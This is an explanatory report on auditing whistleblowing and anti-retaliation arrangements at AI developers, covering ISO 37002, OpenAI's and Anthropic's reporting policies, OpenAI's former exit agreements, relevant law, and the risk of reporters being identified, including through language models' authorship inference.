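- Receiving. The organisation offers ways to report that people can find and use, and acknowledges what arrives.
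- Assessing. Somebody decides how serious and urgent the report is, who should handle it, and whether the reporter is at risk of punishment.
- Addressing. The organisation investigates impartially and supports the people involved.
- Concluding. It decides what to do, tells the reporter, closes the case and records any lessons.

ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, so a lawful mistake can qualify. The engineer's 300 unfinished test attempts fit this definition more easily than they fit SB 53.

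The standard also covers how an organisation runs the system. Speeki, a compliance company, points out that it shares its layout and much of its wording with ISO's other management standards, such as the one on bribery. That layout includes sections on leadership, support and performance evaluation. Directors and executives should back and oversee the system, the people who run it need enough money, training and independence, and somebody should regularly measure and audit the results.

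The July 2021 edition of ISO 37002 was still current in June 2026, according to a catalogue entry. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so an auditor should check for a new edition before starting.

### Turning a recommendation into a test

Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards* explains that ISO 37002 is voluntary guidance. It contains recommendations, not requirements, so a developer cannot breach it and could claim to follow it while doing very little. An auditor therefore has to rewrite each recommendation as a statement that evidence could prove false.

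A developer cannot fail the recommendation to acknowledge reports promptly until somebody defines "promptly". A testable version would be: "For every report received between January and June, the case log shows an acknowledgement within two business days." The two-day limit should come from a law, the developer's own policy or an agreement made before the fieldwork. If the auditor chooses the limit after seeing the log, the developer can fairly object.

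The same approach works for the rest of the standard:

- Receiving: a contractor without a company login can submit a report and read the reply.
- Assessing: the case log names the person who chose the route for each report, and that person had not worked on the matter in question.
- Addressing: somebody able to judge the technical evidence examined it, and nobody who had approved the release controlled the inquiry.
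- Concluding: the reporter received the decision and the reasons for it before the case closed.
- Leadership: the head of the reporting channel met a board committee without executives present at least once in the past year.
- Resources: no case waited more than a week for a qualified investigator.
- Evaluation: in the past year, somebody outside the channel's staff checked a sample of closed cases and gave the results to the board.

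At this stage the auditor looks only for a written rule behind each statement, and marks the statement as promised, partly promised or absent. Saying the company "will" notify its audit committee counts as a promise, but saying it "may" does not. "As appropriate" usually means somebody will decide case by case, so the auditor needs to find out who.

### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January 2026 separates misconduct from AI safety concerns and promises much more to people who report misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to a team such as Compliance or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved, and reports to the appropriate manager to agree on the outcome. Except in extenuating circumstances, OpenAI updates the reporter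 within 30 days of the report. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

This route covers all four of ISO's stages. Its weakest point is the agreement with a manager, because the policy mentions a conflict-of-interest check when OpenAI assigns the case but not at the end. An auditor should list the managers who agreed outcomes and check whether any had a stake in the result.

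OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary discussion, such as research or launch meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts. It may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision. The policy sets no deadline for any of these steps, and OpenAI states that the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

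There is a good argument for a lighter process. A formal investigation is meant to find somebody who broke a rule, and an engineer who has found a counting error may not want colleagues questioned like suspects. OpenAI's stated goal of determining whether the right decision-makers have sufficient information is also sensible for an escalation path.

But the policy does not commit Compliance to checking what the decision-makers read. In the engineer's case, Compliance might learn that an executive approved the release after a safety review and conclude that the process had worked, even though the executive saw only "testing complete, one open item". OpenAI also promises to tell anonymous reporters when a review has ended, but to communicate outcomes only "to the extent appropriate". This falls short of ISO's concluding stage.

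The boundary between the two routes is unclear. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. It classes violations of AI safety law and intentional violations of its own safety policies as misconduct. Because SB 53 obliges the company to follow its published framework, an accidental breach could be either a safety concern or misconduct. Whoever sorts the report therefore decides whether the deadlines apply.

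An auditor can test the sorting on past reports. Suppose 20 reports in six months mention safety. The auditor classifies them using the policy's definitions before looking at Compliance's classifications, and finds six that allege a possible legal violation. Compliance treated two of the six as misconduct and four as safety concerns, and three of those four got no reply for more than a week. The auditor should read Compliance's reasons before calling any of the four misclassified, since the definitions leave room for disagreement. If Compliance recorded no reasons, the auditor should report that as a finding.

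### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, published in December 2025, covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic said that a separate internal policy covers violations of law, company policies and its standards more broadly. An outsider can therefore assess only part of the system, but an auditor should ask for both documents and check that together they cover every concern.

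By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) identified the officer as Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and noted that reports about the officer's own behaviour go to the company's president. This conflict rule is clear but narrow. The officer is responsible for making the framework work, so a report about a badly run test may embarrass the officer without accusing them of anything, and it would probably still go to them.

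Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that staff can instead report to a board member or committee, a compliance or risk chief, the legal department, human resources or an independent third party, among others. An auditor should check what each recipient does with a report. If they all forward reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the concern reaches the same person whichever recipient the engineer chooses.

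A revision in February 2026 added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about potential breaches. The policy does not treat these informal conversations as reports. That may encourage questions from people who are unsure whether they have found a breach and would otherwise say nothing, but it also means that a concern may never become a report. If the engineer asks whether counting unfinished attempts as failures breaches the framework, and hears that it probably does not, the matter can end there without an entry in the case log. The auditor should ask how many inquiries staff made and how many became reports. If nobody keeps count, a list of dates, subjects and answers, without names, would be enough.

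The policy also provides for quarterly board updates and periodic hotline tests, which correspond to ISO's provisions on leadership and evaluation. Both are easy to audit, because board papers should contain four updates a year and each hotline test should have a date, a result and a record of any repair. AIWI described Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its internal whistleblowing system.

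For each report, an auditor should use the policy versions in force on the day it arrived. The Future of Life Institute assessed a text dated 24 March 2026, so the December document is out of date. Anthropic aligned the February revision with version 3.0 of its framework, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The auditor should also check that the reporting policy does not refer to duties that Anthropic has since changed or removed.

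### The two policies side by side

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, as revised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct and AI safety concerns, including lawful ones | Suspected breaches of the safety framework; an unpublished policy covers other matters |
| Recipient | Misconduct: managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, the Integrity Line and others. Safety: ordinary discussion, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer by default, with alternatives |
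| Conflict rule | Misconduct: a check before the case is assigned. Safety: none stated | Reports about the officer's behaviour go to the president |
| Deadlines | Misconduct: acknowledgement in two business days, update in 30 days. Safety: none | None credited by the Future of Life Institute |
| Route to the board | Misconduct: may notify the Audit Committee. Safety: may escalate to the Safety and Security Committee | Quarterly updates; staff can also approach a board member or committee |
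| Appeal | None stated | None credited by the Future of Life Institute |
| Published measures | None | Commits to monitoring, reviews and hotline tests, but publishes no regular figures |

OpenAI's policy is better for an engineer whose concern does not involve a breach of the framework. Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's, gives the board a regular reason to ask about the channel. For reports covered by SB 53, both companies must provide monthly updates and share the reports with directors quarterly, even where their policies omit these duties.

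Neither procedure provides for an appeal, which is a serious gap. If Compliance or the Responsible Scaling Officer misunderstands a technical concern, the reporter has no stated way to have someone else review it. An engineer at either company could report the concern again to another recipient, but that person may simply ask the first one what happened.

### How outside organisations rate the policies

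AIWI has reviewed OpenAI's policy in the most detail. It first assessed the company's three-page 2024 policy against the EU Whistleblower Directive and principles from the campaign group Transparency International. Its expert reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group that wrote ISO 37002. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) then compared the resulting recommendations with the new 13-page policy and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the 13, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the feedback arrived, so the changes may not have been a response to it.

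AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, but found that the text did not make clear whether Compliance was independent of Legal, HR and executives. It also faulted the policy for lacking an appeal, performance measures and a separate process for reports about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of these things without writing them down. It praised the new two-day and 30-day commitments without noting that they appear only under misconduct, which matters to anyone with a safety concern.

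The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, scores companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items drawn from ISO 37002, the EU Directive and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, with some added about AI safety. Each item is worth up to 10 points, and a company gets zero for any item on which the institute found no information. The evidence includes public documents and the companies' own survey answers. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) is the source of the earlier scores below.

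| Company | Score out of 10, 2025 | Score out of 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These scores are too unstable to rank the top three companies. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.7 although the company had reported no changes since the previous year. On individual items, its confidentiality score rose from 2 to 8, while its score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0.

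Some of OpenAI's marks are hard to reconcile with its policy. The Future of Life Institute gave it 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, which the policy explicitly offers through the Integrity Line. It also gave OpenAI full marks for timely acknowledgement and feedback, although the policy's deadlines do not cover safety concerns. The overall score is the average of five category averages. Changing the anonymity mark to 10 would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. Then changing the acknowledgement and feedback marks to 0 would lower it to about 4.8.

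The index is more useful for finding gaps that the companies share. One category covers performance measures, record-keeping, training and independent certification, and the only score above zero there in 2026 was Meta's 10 for training. A zero may mean that a company does nothing or that it has published nothing, so an auditor should ask the company for the relevant documents. The two organisations' assessments are not fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies and used the institute's data in its own review of OpenAI.

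In a broader study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, rather than their reporting policies, on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score on the governance criteria, which include whether a company encourages staff to speak up, was 20%.

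Two of Stelling and colleagues' governance findings bear directly on escalation. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a framework combining the best practices from all the companies would score 75% on governance, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The study covers only frameworks, however, so a company that describes its reporting channel in a separate policy may get little credit for it.

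### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have made public

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct, which covers employees and the extended workforce, describes reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. Google DeepMind's 2025 survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute published, describe far stronger arrangements. The company said its policies cover credible safety concerns even when nobody has broken a specific rule. It also said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that reporters may escalate internally or to regulators if it misses a deadline.

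On paper, these deadlines would be better than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published for safety concerns. But the only evidence outsiders have is a set of multiple-choice answers, and the Future of Life Institute itself gave the company 0 for acknowledgement within seven days. An auditor with access could read the internal policy and check ten cases in an afternoon to find out whether the deadlines exist and are met.

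Meta summarises its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy in its public code of conduct but keeps the full text internal. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing further protocols for reports about its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. These reports would all ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An auditor should ask what happens when a report criticises one of those people, and how it reaches a director. Meta did not answer the survey for the 2025 edition. Its score more than doubled after it did answer, so at least part of the rise may reflect better disclosure rather than better protection.

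xAI has published the least of the three. It has stated that employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, it said that its unpublished policy explicitly covered violations of laws and regulations, but did not select breaches of its safety framework or lawful safety concerns. It also reported no deadlines for acknowledging, updating or resolving reports. The engineer's concern could easily fall outside such a policy. xAI did not complete the 2026 survey.

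Public pressure on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies has had mixed results. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, replied when asked whether they would publish theirs. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that an AI company he did not name had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for publication. Publishing would hardly be a radical step, since companies such as Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already release annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the Future of Life Institute.

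### What a published text can prove

The main objection to this approach is that a policy shows only what a company intends, or wants others to think it intends. AIWI itself says that "policies are statements – not action". Boeing had a Speak Up channel, but staff still doubted that reporting was safe. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Stelling and colleagues list the gap between documented commitments and practice as a limitation of their study.

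The objection rules out using a good policy as evidence that concerns reach decision-makers, but it has less force against the other uses of the policy. If a developer promises to acknowledge concerns within two business days, the auditor has a criterion that the developer cannot easily dispute. Without that promise, they might spend weeks arguing about whether nine days was too slow.

OpenAI's policy does not mention quarterly sharing with directors. The company may still do it, and SB 53 does not require the policy to describe it, so the auditor should record the omission and then ask for the board papers. The omission matters even if everyone currently performs the step, because a new head of Compliance could drop it without changing the policy.

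Comparing documents can also expose confusion inside a company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or board committee. Its policy names neither as a recipient, although the recipients it lists for misconduct reports are only examples. If the survey answer is right, employees who rely on the policy may not know about the route that would help them most when a report concerns an executive. The auditor can ask the Compliance team and the committee's chair separately how an employee would use this route. Different answers would suggest that the route doesn't exist in practice.

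Employees may read the written procedure before deciding whether to report, so its wording can affect behaviour even when nobody follows it closely. AIWI thinks that well-informed insiders may avoid OpenAI's channel if its independence and enforceability remain unclear, especially for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks. A vague policy can therefore be one reason an auditor later finds few or no reports in the case log. AIWI also warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it explicitly grants them and the employment contract does not disclaim them. An auditor has to read the contracts as well to determine whether a promise against retaliation binds the company.

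## Reviewing employment agreements for clauses that deter reporting

A developer can promise in its policy that staff may report concerns freely, yet its signed contracts may let it sue them or take back their shares for doing so. To check for this, an auditor collects every contract template, reads a sample of signed copies, classifies the clauses, and finds out what the developer told staff about them. The exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024 are the best-documented example of what such a review can find.

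### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. It vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose even vested equity unless they signed a release. The release barred them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign, although the original contract allowed 60, and extended the deadline when they objected.

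Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, about 85% of his family's net worth, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He still had the ordinary duty of confidentiality after refusing.

After Vox published the story in May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Business Insider reported that Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that included the power to cancel equity and bore his signature. The signature does not prove that he read the clause, but a former employee later declared in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew (Fortune (2025)). An auditor could more easily establish how long OpenAI took to act than what Altman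 knew. The company said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, yet it was still using the restrictive wording in exit documents on 29 April.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released past signers from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised.

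### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June, 13 current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked developers for four commitments:

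- No agreement that bans criticism over risks, and no loss of vested benefits for such criticism.
- A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- A culture in which staff can raise risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

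The last commitment is the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that became public in July alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in its agreements with staff. The complaint alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to waive whistleblower awards, and to keep the agreements secret, and that their non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers' lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every contract containing a non-disclosure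 agreement, fine OpenAI for the improper ones, and make it notify all past and current employees of their rights.

The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, so the allegations remain untested. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman, asking among other things how many requests OpenAI had received from employees to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley (2024)). An auditor could usefully ask the same question, because any such request suggests that an employee thought they needed permission.

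### What the law forbids

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The SEC has fined companies for several kinds of wording.

| Company and year | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | $130,000 | Witnesses in internal investigations needed the legal department's approval to discuss them |
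| BlueLinx, 2016 | $265,000 | Departing staff had to waive awards, and some had to notify the company before disclosing information |
| Brink's, 2022 | $400,000 | Confidentiality terms had no exception for whistleblowing and threatened $75,000 in damages |
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | $225,000 | Departing staff had to waive awards |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | $10 million | Contracts barred disclosure, and departing staff had to state that they had filed no complaints |
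| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | $18 million | Clients could answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves |

The SEC fined KBR under Rule 21F-17 without any evidence that the company's confidentiality wording had silenced anyone, so an auditor can report a defective clause without finding an employee whom it deterred. The SEC also applied the rule to Monolith, a privately held company, so a developer is not exempt just because its shares are not publicly traded. But the rule protects only communications with the SEC about possible securities law violations, which many safety concerns do not involve.

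Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, added by SB 53, prohibits a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Protected reports include those made to the Attorney General, federal authorities and managers. Because the ban covers enforcement, a developer cannot use a contract that predates the law to block such a report.

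Two older California laws apply to more employees. Section 1102.5(a) prohibits employers from adopting or enforcing policies that stop staff from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Section 12964.5 of the Government Code restricts non-disparagement clauses that would stop employees from discussing unlawful workplace acts. It also generally gives people at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's seven days might have met that minimum, so an auditor should record how much time people had and how much pressure they were under, as well as whether the deadline was lawful.

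Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from a worker who wasn't given it. A missing notice is easy to spot and often means that nobody has reviewed the template since the law changed in 2016.

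None of these laws clearly protects the engineer with the 300 unfinished test attempts, so the wording of the contract matters most for that person.

### Collecting the templates and sampling signed copies

An auditor who asked only for OpenAI's employment contract would have missed the company's power to cancel equity, which was in its corporate documents. The request should include offer letters and confidentiality, equity, separation, settlement, contractor and arbitration agreements, along with the rules for selling shares. Staff at a private company may be able to sell shares only in sales the company organises, so the power to exclude them can deter them from reporting almost as much as the power to cancel their equity. The auditor also needs the templates for each country, the statements witnesses sign in internal investigations, and the dates each version was in use.

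Signed copies show whether managers used the approved version and what they changed. Suppose 180 people who have left a developer since 2022 signed separation agreements. The auditor reads every agreement signed by someone from a safety team, plus a random sample of 30 others that covers each version of the template. If 3% of the others contain an unusual clause, the sample has only about a 60% chance of including one. When the files are electronic, the auditor should also search all of them for words such as "disparage", "prior written consent" and "forfeit".

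The emails sent with each agreement belong in the sample too. A lawful contract can still frighten people if HR tells them they will lose their shares unless they sign by Friday. Former employees can supply their own copies, which guards against gaps in the developer's files.

### How each clause deters

| Clause | Why people stay silent | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | It can cover true statements, and nobody knows in advance which ones the company will object to | Delete it, or exempt all good-faith safety concerns |
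| Confidentiality without an exception | Almost everything an engineer knows about a model is confidential | Name the people and agencies who may receive a report |
| Duty to notify the company before speaking to an agency | The reporter loses anonymity, and the company can prepare its defence or retaliate | State that no notice or permission is necessary |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | The reporter still risks a career but gives up the compensation | Delete it and confirm that staff may keep any award |
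| Loss of vested equity | The company can impose a huge cost without going to court | Make vested equity, and the right to sell it, independent of what the holder says |

A mandatory arbitration clause can keep a retaliation claim out of open court, where colleagues might learn from it, even though the clause does not prohibit reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already bars employers from forcing section 806 claims into arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues note that the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same for the claims it creates.

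Confidentiality clauses may silence more people than the non-disparagement clauses that attracted most of the attention in 2024. One former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement said the risk of financial penalties never affected their decisions. They considered confidentiality a stronger restraint because it covers any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company. A developer can also cite a broad confidentiality rule to justify dismissing someone who raised a concern.

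### The case for confidentiality, and a repaired clause

Developers have good reasons to keep secrets, since a competitor could copy a training method and a criminal could use an unpublished account of how a model carried out a cyberattack. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It still prohibits revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, partly because of the implications for US national security. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets.

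This is a stronger argument against telling the press than against telling a regulator, which can keep information confidential. It is also stronger for trade secrets than for other confidential material. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defines trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to replicate a system and gain a competitive advantage, and separates them from material such as internal discussions. To warn about the 300 attempts, the engineer needs to disclose the test records and the 20% threshold, but not the model's weights or code.

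An invented defective clause might read:

> Employee shall not disclose any non-public information about the Company's models, testing or safety practices to any third party without prior written consent, except as required by law. Employee shall notify Legal before communicating with any government agency.

The exception in this clause is almost useless, because the law rarely requires an employee to volunteer a concern. A repaired version could say:

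> You must protect the Company's confidential information. But nothing in this or any other agreement prevents you from reporting a possible violation of law, or a good-faith concern about serious harm, to a government agency, the Company's board or reporting channels, or your own lawyer. You do not need permission, you do not have to tell the Company, and you may keep any award. Your report may include relevant confidential information. The Company will not cancel vested equity, or restrict its sale, because of a report.

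The template should then add the federal immunity notice and advise people to arrange a secure method with the agency before sending model weights or similar material. It should not require this, because a requirement could itself impede a report. Under the clause, the developer can still sue someone who gives its code to a competitor. The clause does not settle whether staff may disclose information to the press, and a developer that wants to prohibit this should at least have a working route to its board. OpenAI (2026) already tells staff in its policy that they need not notify the company before going to an outside authority. An auditor should check that OpenAI's contracts give staff the same right.

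### What other developers have disclosed

For *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether any of their agreements could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their clauses limit only public disclosure and explicitly allow staff to speak internally or to regulators. OpenAI added that it had no non-disparagement clauses except in specific mutual agreements. Anthropic said it included no such restrictions, and xAI did not answer.

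In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. The company had begun removing these terms in June and promised not to enforce them against people raising safety concerns. The co-founder said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them, but a former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. An auditor could settle that disagreement by reading the former employee's signed agreement.

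Employees who sign non-disparagement agreements can face fines if the company enforces them. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US National Labor Relations Board ruled some of Meta's broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal. It also cites a British MP's statement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order against disparaging the company. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

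### Why signers have to be told

Correcting a template changes only the contracts that people sign afterwards. Former employees' agreements keep the old wording, and if it forbids them to discuss the agreement, they can't easily ask each other whether it still applies. The SEC fined D. E. Shaw, which was slower to correct its contracts, even though the firm had told staff in 2017 that they could speak to regulators. In its settlement, KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees who had signed the old statement.

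OpenAI wrote to some former staff that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and released others only from particular clauses. One recipient noticed that he was still forbidden to reveal the agreement had existed, so he asked HR for permission before saying he was free of it. Another pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal status of an email unclear. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper was confident that OpenAI had released most people, but found that those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably hear from the company unless they asked.

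A good release notice identifies the cancelled clauses, binds the company, and says that the recipient may talk about both the old agreement and the release. It should also tell people with mutual agreements that they can still report safety concerns. The auditor compares the list of signers with proof of delivery. If a developer with 180 signed agreements emailed 165 people and 20 messages bounced, at most 145 received the correction. The other 35 may still believe that they could lose their shares for calling a regulator.

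## Checking whether anonymous reporting is really anonymous

An employee who fears losing a job or shares may prefer to report without giving a name, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees do so. But a developer that calls its channel anonymous could mean that nobody at the company will look for the reporter's identity, that the system does not record it, or that nobody could infer it. A company can forbid managers to look for a name that its servers still store. Even if the system records no name, a manager may recognise the reporter from the events described.

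### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

In October 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through its Integrity Line. The January 2026 policy does not contain that ban. In it, OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it will respect requests for anonymity. A technical barrier is stronger than a rule if it works, but it doesn't stop a manager from guessing who wrote a report based on its content. An auditor should ask whether the ban still appears in another document, such as the employee handbook, and if not, why OpenAI dropped it.

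OpenAI does not promise in either version that nobody could infer who wrote a report. Its appendix for EU countries comes closest. It repeats the Whistleblower Directive's rule against revealing identifying details to anyone beyond authorised staff, but those staff can still work out who wrote the report. OpenAI also says it may need to confirm the identity of people who report harassment in South Korea.

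Anthropic uses NAVEX, a commercial hotline provider, for anonymous reports about breaches of its safety framework, according to AIWI. An outside provider can keep identifying records away from the developer, but whether it does depends on the contract. Using an outside provider also doesn't stop a manager from guessing who made a report, so the auditor should check whether Anthropic's policy and staff guidance explicitly ban trying to identify reporters.

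In a survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025) distinguished policies that merely allow anonymous reports from those with specific technical protections, such as an anonymous hotline. An auditor also needs to find out what the hotline records.

### How an identity leaks

If staff reach the reporting form through the company intranet, the sign-on system may record who opened it before the hotline provider receives anything. Encryption hides what a person types, but the office network can still log that a particular laptop contacted the hotline's website at 2:05 p.m. If a report arrives at 2:20 and nobody else visited the site that day, the log identifies the author. OpenAI's 2026 policy links to the Integrity Line through a public address and what looks like an internal shortcut, which could record who clicks it.

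A company-managed laptop may also run security software that records websites visited, files copied and sometimes the screen. Protecting model weights is a good reason to monitor laptops this closely, so an auditor should not expect AI developers to switch the software off.

Attachments can reveal who sent a report. A text document can contain its author's name, and a screenshot may show a username. Even without an attachment, a report that quotes a draft can expose the sender if the document system shows that only four people opened that draft.

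The risk of being identified can begin before someone writes a report and continue after they send it. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a former insider who said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. Later, a case handler may naturally ask something like "Were you at the meeting?", and an honest answer narrows down who the reporter could be. A two-week silence that matches someone's holiday also narrows it down.

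### Why small teams are the hardest case

In a small research team, facts that few people know are the most dangerous clue to a reporter's identity, because switching to a personal phone doesn't remove them from the report. While hundreds of people at a large bank might notice the same false expense claim, perhaps only six at an AI developer understand how a particular cyberattack test handles unfinished attempts.

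The engineer with the 300 unfinished attempts has an even worse problem because they told a manager about the attempts on the first day. An anonymous report on the same subject a week later would point to the engineer. The anonymous line therefore works less well for people who turn to it because a manager ignored them than for people who have said nothing yet.

Suppose 12 people attended a meeting, and one of them describes it in an anonymous report. With no other information, each has a 1 in 12 chance of being the author, or about 8%. The report includes a detail that only three of them knew, so each of those three has a 1 in 3 chance. Somebody then compares the report with old emails and judges that the writing fits one of the three eight times better than either of the others. The odds are then 8 to 1 to 1, so that person is 80% likely to be the author.

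Neither clue would have been enough alone. The detail alone gives each of the three a 33% chance of being the writer. If the writing fitted one person eight times better than each of the other 11, style alone would give that person a chance of 8 in 19, or 42%. The 80% figure also assumes that the three kept the detail to themselves. If, before comparing styles, there was a one in five chance that somebody else had heard it and written the report, and that person's style fits no better than the two weaker matches, the figure falls to about 74%.

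This evidence would not satisfy a court, but it may be enough for a manager deciding whom to leave out of the next project. In one case out of five, that manager would be punishing someone who had not written the report.

### What language models can infer from a text

Comparing writing styles used to take a specialist. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The models saw one review at a time, with no internet access, writing samples or list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right person for 55% of the reviews.

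This should worry AI researchers in particular, because many of them write this kind of review. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. A safety researcher with a long list of papers is therefore much more exposed than an infrastructure engineer who has never published.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. When she tested it on writing by friends who had published little, it could not identify them but sometimes named other people in their social circle. In an office, the same mistake could direct suspicion at a better-known colleague. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that another journalist repeated the test successfully,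 but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which may have been in the model's training data.

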